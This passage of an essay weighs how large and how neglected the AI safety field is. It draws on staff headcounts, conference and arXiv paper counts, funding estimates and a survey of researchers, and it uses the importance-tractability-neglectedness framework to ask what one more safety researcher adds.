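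| McAleese's update | September 2025 | The same, with a longer list | About 1,100 FTEs |
| Olson | March 2026 | Safety staff at four AI companies | About 373 people |
| Arb Research | 2025 | People who adjust models' behaviour through their outputs | More than 500 FTEs |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Papers on safety, including robustness, bias and explanation | 45,000 papers, about 2% of AI articles |
| Three-conference project | First half of 2026 | Papers on safety, without fairness | 999 papers, 8.3% of those accepted |
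| McAleese | 2024 | Grants for research on advanced AI | $111 million |
| Chuzeville | 2025 | Philanthropy for safety, strictly defined | $220 million |
| *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | 2025 | Grants from safety funders, broadly defined | About $550 million |

Safety makes up 2% of papers in ETO's count and 8.3% in the conference project's, so a writer can make the field look small or healthy by choosing which figure to cite. ETO's percentage is lower even though ETO defines safety more broadly. This is partly because ETO compares safety with everything published about AI, including a huge number of papers that apply AI to other subjects, while the conference project looks only at machine learning conferences. ETO's percentage also covers years when safety was a less popular subject.

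### What the counts leave out

All the paper counts miss work that companies don't publish, and the headcounts miss people outside safety organisations. McAleese accepts that the list would omit a researcher who divides their time between alignment and ordinary work on language models.

The conference papers suggest that this second group is large. The project could check 954 of the safety papers from 2026 and found that only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search missed some links, but most of the other 804 papers probably came from people no headcount includes. If each of those papers had three authors who worked on none of the others, and each author spent a quarter of the year on it, the two conferences alone would account for about 600 FTEs, which is roughly McAleese's figure for the entire technical field.

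Looking only at conferences undercounts safety research, because much of it appears in blog posts, preprints and workshops. The project found just nine papers in almost eight years on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The Arb Research review lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year.

A count also gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, so there is no sign that safety work is of unusually low academic quality. But other researchers may cite a paper for reasons unrelated to preventing a catastrophe.

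Research done by AI systems makes headcounts harder to interpret too. If agents like those OpenAI uses for internal research let each safety researcher do twice as much, safety work could double with no change in headcount. But researchers who make models more capable use the same agents, so safety's share of the work might not change.

### Why paper counts became less reliable in 2026

Many paper counts rely on the preprint server arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then did so again in two. Submissions to the AI section grew more than sixfold in the last two years, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

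Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase. Before these tools, a paper took a fairly predictable amount of human work, so the number of papers was a rough guide to effort. It is now a less reliable guide, because a team that needs half as much time per paper can publish twice as many with the same staff. Moderators have also seen more "thin" papers on narrow subjects and more projects split into several papers.

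Using safety's share of papers instead of the total solves the problem only if AI tools have increased output equally in every area, which they probably haven't. A researcher who tests how a chatbot responds to harmful requests can automate most of the work, unlike someone who runs a long study with human participants. Safety's share could therefore rise or fall even if no one changed research topics.

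On 1 October 2026, arXiv began temporarily limiting each person to two submissions a month. The limit counts only against the person who uploads a paper, so a team can divide the uploads among its members. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again that month, to a record 42,152. The cap still complicates any comparison with earlier months, because it affects prolific authors more than others and nobody knows how many of them work on safety.

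Conference counts are more reliable because reviewers reject most submissions, and ETO's figures end before the recent surge. But the three conferences also accepted 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. Paper counts from 2025 onwards therefore need to be checked against a headcount of researchers when used as a measure of effort.

### From a small number to a neglected problem

People in the effective altruism movement often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, tractable if extra work makes real progress on it, and neglected if few people work on it. These can be defined so that multiplying them gives the good that one more person would do:

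- importance = good done for each 1% of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in people
- neglectedness = percentage by which one more person increases the total

In a field of 1,000 people, one more is an increase of 0.1%. In a field of 100,000, it is an increase of 0.001%.

Many users of this framework assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of the people working on a problem achieves the same amount. If R is the number of people and k combines importance and tractability, the total value of their work is

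V(R) = k × ln(R)

and one more person adds approximately

k / R

With the same k, the next person is worth k/1,000 in the smaller field and k/100,000 in the larger one, a hundredth as much. This is what McAleese means by saying that the value of additional work is proportional to how neglected an area is.

The formula for the value of another safety researcher contains the number of safety researchers but not the number of capability researchers, though people often compare the two. McAleese's 2025 count comes to about 1,100 safety staff, and Todd estimated in 2022 that more than 100,000 researchers were working to make AI more capable. The number of capability researchers drops out even if the value of safety work depends on the relative size of the two fields. If the value is k × ln(S/C), where S is the number of safety researchers and C the number of capability researchers, one more safety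 researcher still adds about k/S. C matters only if it changes k, for instance because faster progress makes safety work more urgent.

An error in the headcount, however, changes the estimated value of the next researcher by the same factor. McAleese cites a rough estimate that academics contribute about as much to safety as the effective altruism movement does, even after a heavy discount for work only loosely related to safety. If including academics doubles the headcount R from 1,000 to 2,000, the value of the next researcher halves.

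The formula may also be wrong for small fields. It can't hold for very small ones, because k/R grows without limit as R approaches zero. A new field may need shared methods, tools and enough colleagues before anyone can achieve much. Suppose that, up to 5,000 people, the value of a field's work is a × R², where a is a constant. The next person is then worth about 2,000a in a field of 1,000 but 6,000a in a field of 3,000, so a field's small size would be a reason for an individual to go elsewhere. It could still be a good reason for a large funder to expand the field. Adding 4,000 people at once to the field of 1,000 would be worth an average of 6,000a per person, three times as much as adding one person.

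A shortage of supervisors also changes how much an additional researcher adds. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 150 senior researchers can each train five juniors, which leaves 100 of the 850 juniors without a supervisor. Another junior would add almost nothing, while another senior researcher would add their own work and make five more juniors productive. The formula gives the same value, k/1,000, for both.

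This example is probably the closest to the current situation. Posts about hiring in the spring of 2026 described senior people as scarce, which matches what attendees of the Summit on Existential Security wrote about talent. Much of the field's published research also involves mentoring. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had the most papers of any organisation in the conference project. Google DeepMind staff co-authored 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them.

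### Whether safety is neglected

The best argument that safety is neglected is about incentives and doesn't depend on a precise headcount. A company that makes its AI more capable can sell the result, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who never pay for it. Companies therefore have good reason to do less safety research than would be best for everyone. The low grades for existential safety in the AI Safety Index fit this argument, as do the staffing and funding figures, since even the high estimates are small for a problem that could affect all of humanity. If powerful systems arrive within ten or fifteen years, researchers who need several years of training have to start soon.

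This is a good case for more work on the hardest problems, but it is weaker when it relies on the ratio of safety to capability spending. Nobody knows what that ratio should be. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that about 10% of AI research has a medical application, five times the share it gives for safety. That doesn't show whether medicine gets too much attention or safety gets too little. Much capability spending also goes on chips and data centres, and safety research may need far fewer of them. A ratio of one to 100 could be too low, but showing that requires a list of useful work that nobody is doing.

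The unclear boundary between safety and capability research is another reason to doubt these counts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began partly as a safety technique. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that the number of arXiv papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a normal part of building language models. People who work on it now may do a lot to make models safer but be counted as capability researchers. The official safety field can therefore stay small when its ideas succeed, because other researchers take over its work.

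These counts may also make the field look larger than it is. Techniques that make models easier to steer also make them more useful and profitable, so they may speed up the development of dangerous systems. One reader of McAleese's funding post argued that some interpretability research could increase risk for this reason. If so, part of the total should count for less, or even as harm.

The objection that funding may grow faster than the supply of good projects has become more serious in 2026. The funders in the bulletin expect to give about $1.8 billion this year, more than three times as much as in 2025. Chuzeville modelled what could happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders began to give away much of their wealth in 2028. In the main scenario, the money available each year is 31 times the 2025 level, but organisations can make good use of only about four times the 2025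 level. About $20 billion would be unspent by the end of 2032, and the field could not absorb the full annual amount until 2033.

Chuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and it depends heavily on guesses about share prices, donors' plans and how fast organisations can grow. It puts annual funding at only $410 million in 2027, less than a quarter of the bulletin's forecast for 2026, so their definitions of safety must be very different. Still, it shows why a small budget in 2025 is a poor guide to what a donor could achieve in 2028. Money can probably solve a lack of good projects by funding training and the search for talented people, but that takes years and requires a lot of work from the same senior researchers.

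"Safety" may also be too broad a category for judging neglect, because some parts of it are much more crowded than others. Interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers in the conference project, while dangerous-capability tests account for 2%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that only 4% of companies' AI papers address risks from high-stakes uses of AI after release. Grants alone would make interpretability look badly neglected despite its many papers, because companies pay for much of this research themselves. *A genealogy of AI safety* traced only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, while McAleese's list has 40 people working on it at Anthropic alone.

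The claim that AI safety as a whole is neglected is plausible but too vague to guide a decision. The case for neglect is stronger for specific work, such as supervising new researchers or developing ways to control systems more capable than people, where those in the field can point to something useful that isn't getting done.

### What researchers' support for more safety work adds

In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72% of respondents supported prioritizing safety research more. This is good evidence of opinion, but only indirect evidence of what more research would achieve. Respondents had to compare the level they wanted with the level they thought existed, and the counts above show that the existing level is hard to know. The question also didn't include a trade-off, so respondents didn't have to say which other work should shrink.

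People who build AI systems know something about how serious the problems are and whether anyone has promising ideas for solving them, so their support for safety research gives some reason to think k is large. But they weren't asked about the effect of one more researcher or one more million dollars. Someone who wants the field to be ten times larger might also believe that the next hundred recruits would achieve little without more supervisors.

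Support for more safety research rose among survey respondents between 2016 and 2024, even as the field grew several times over. If respondents were judging neglect against a fixed amount of safety research, that growth should have satisfied some of them. More likely, they came to see the problem as larger or more urgent, or didn't notice how much the field had grown. AI Impacts could find out which explanation is right by telling a random half of its respondents how many people work on safety before asking whether there should be more.
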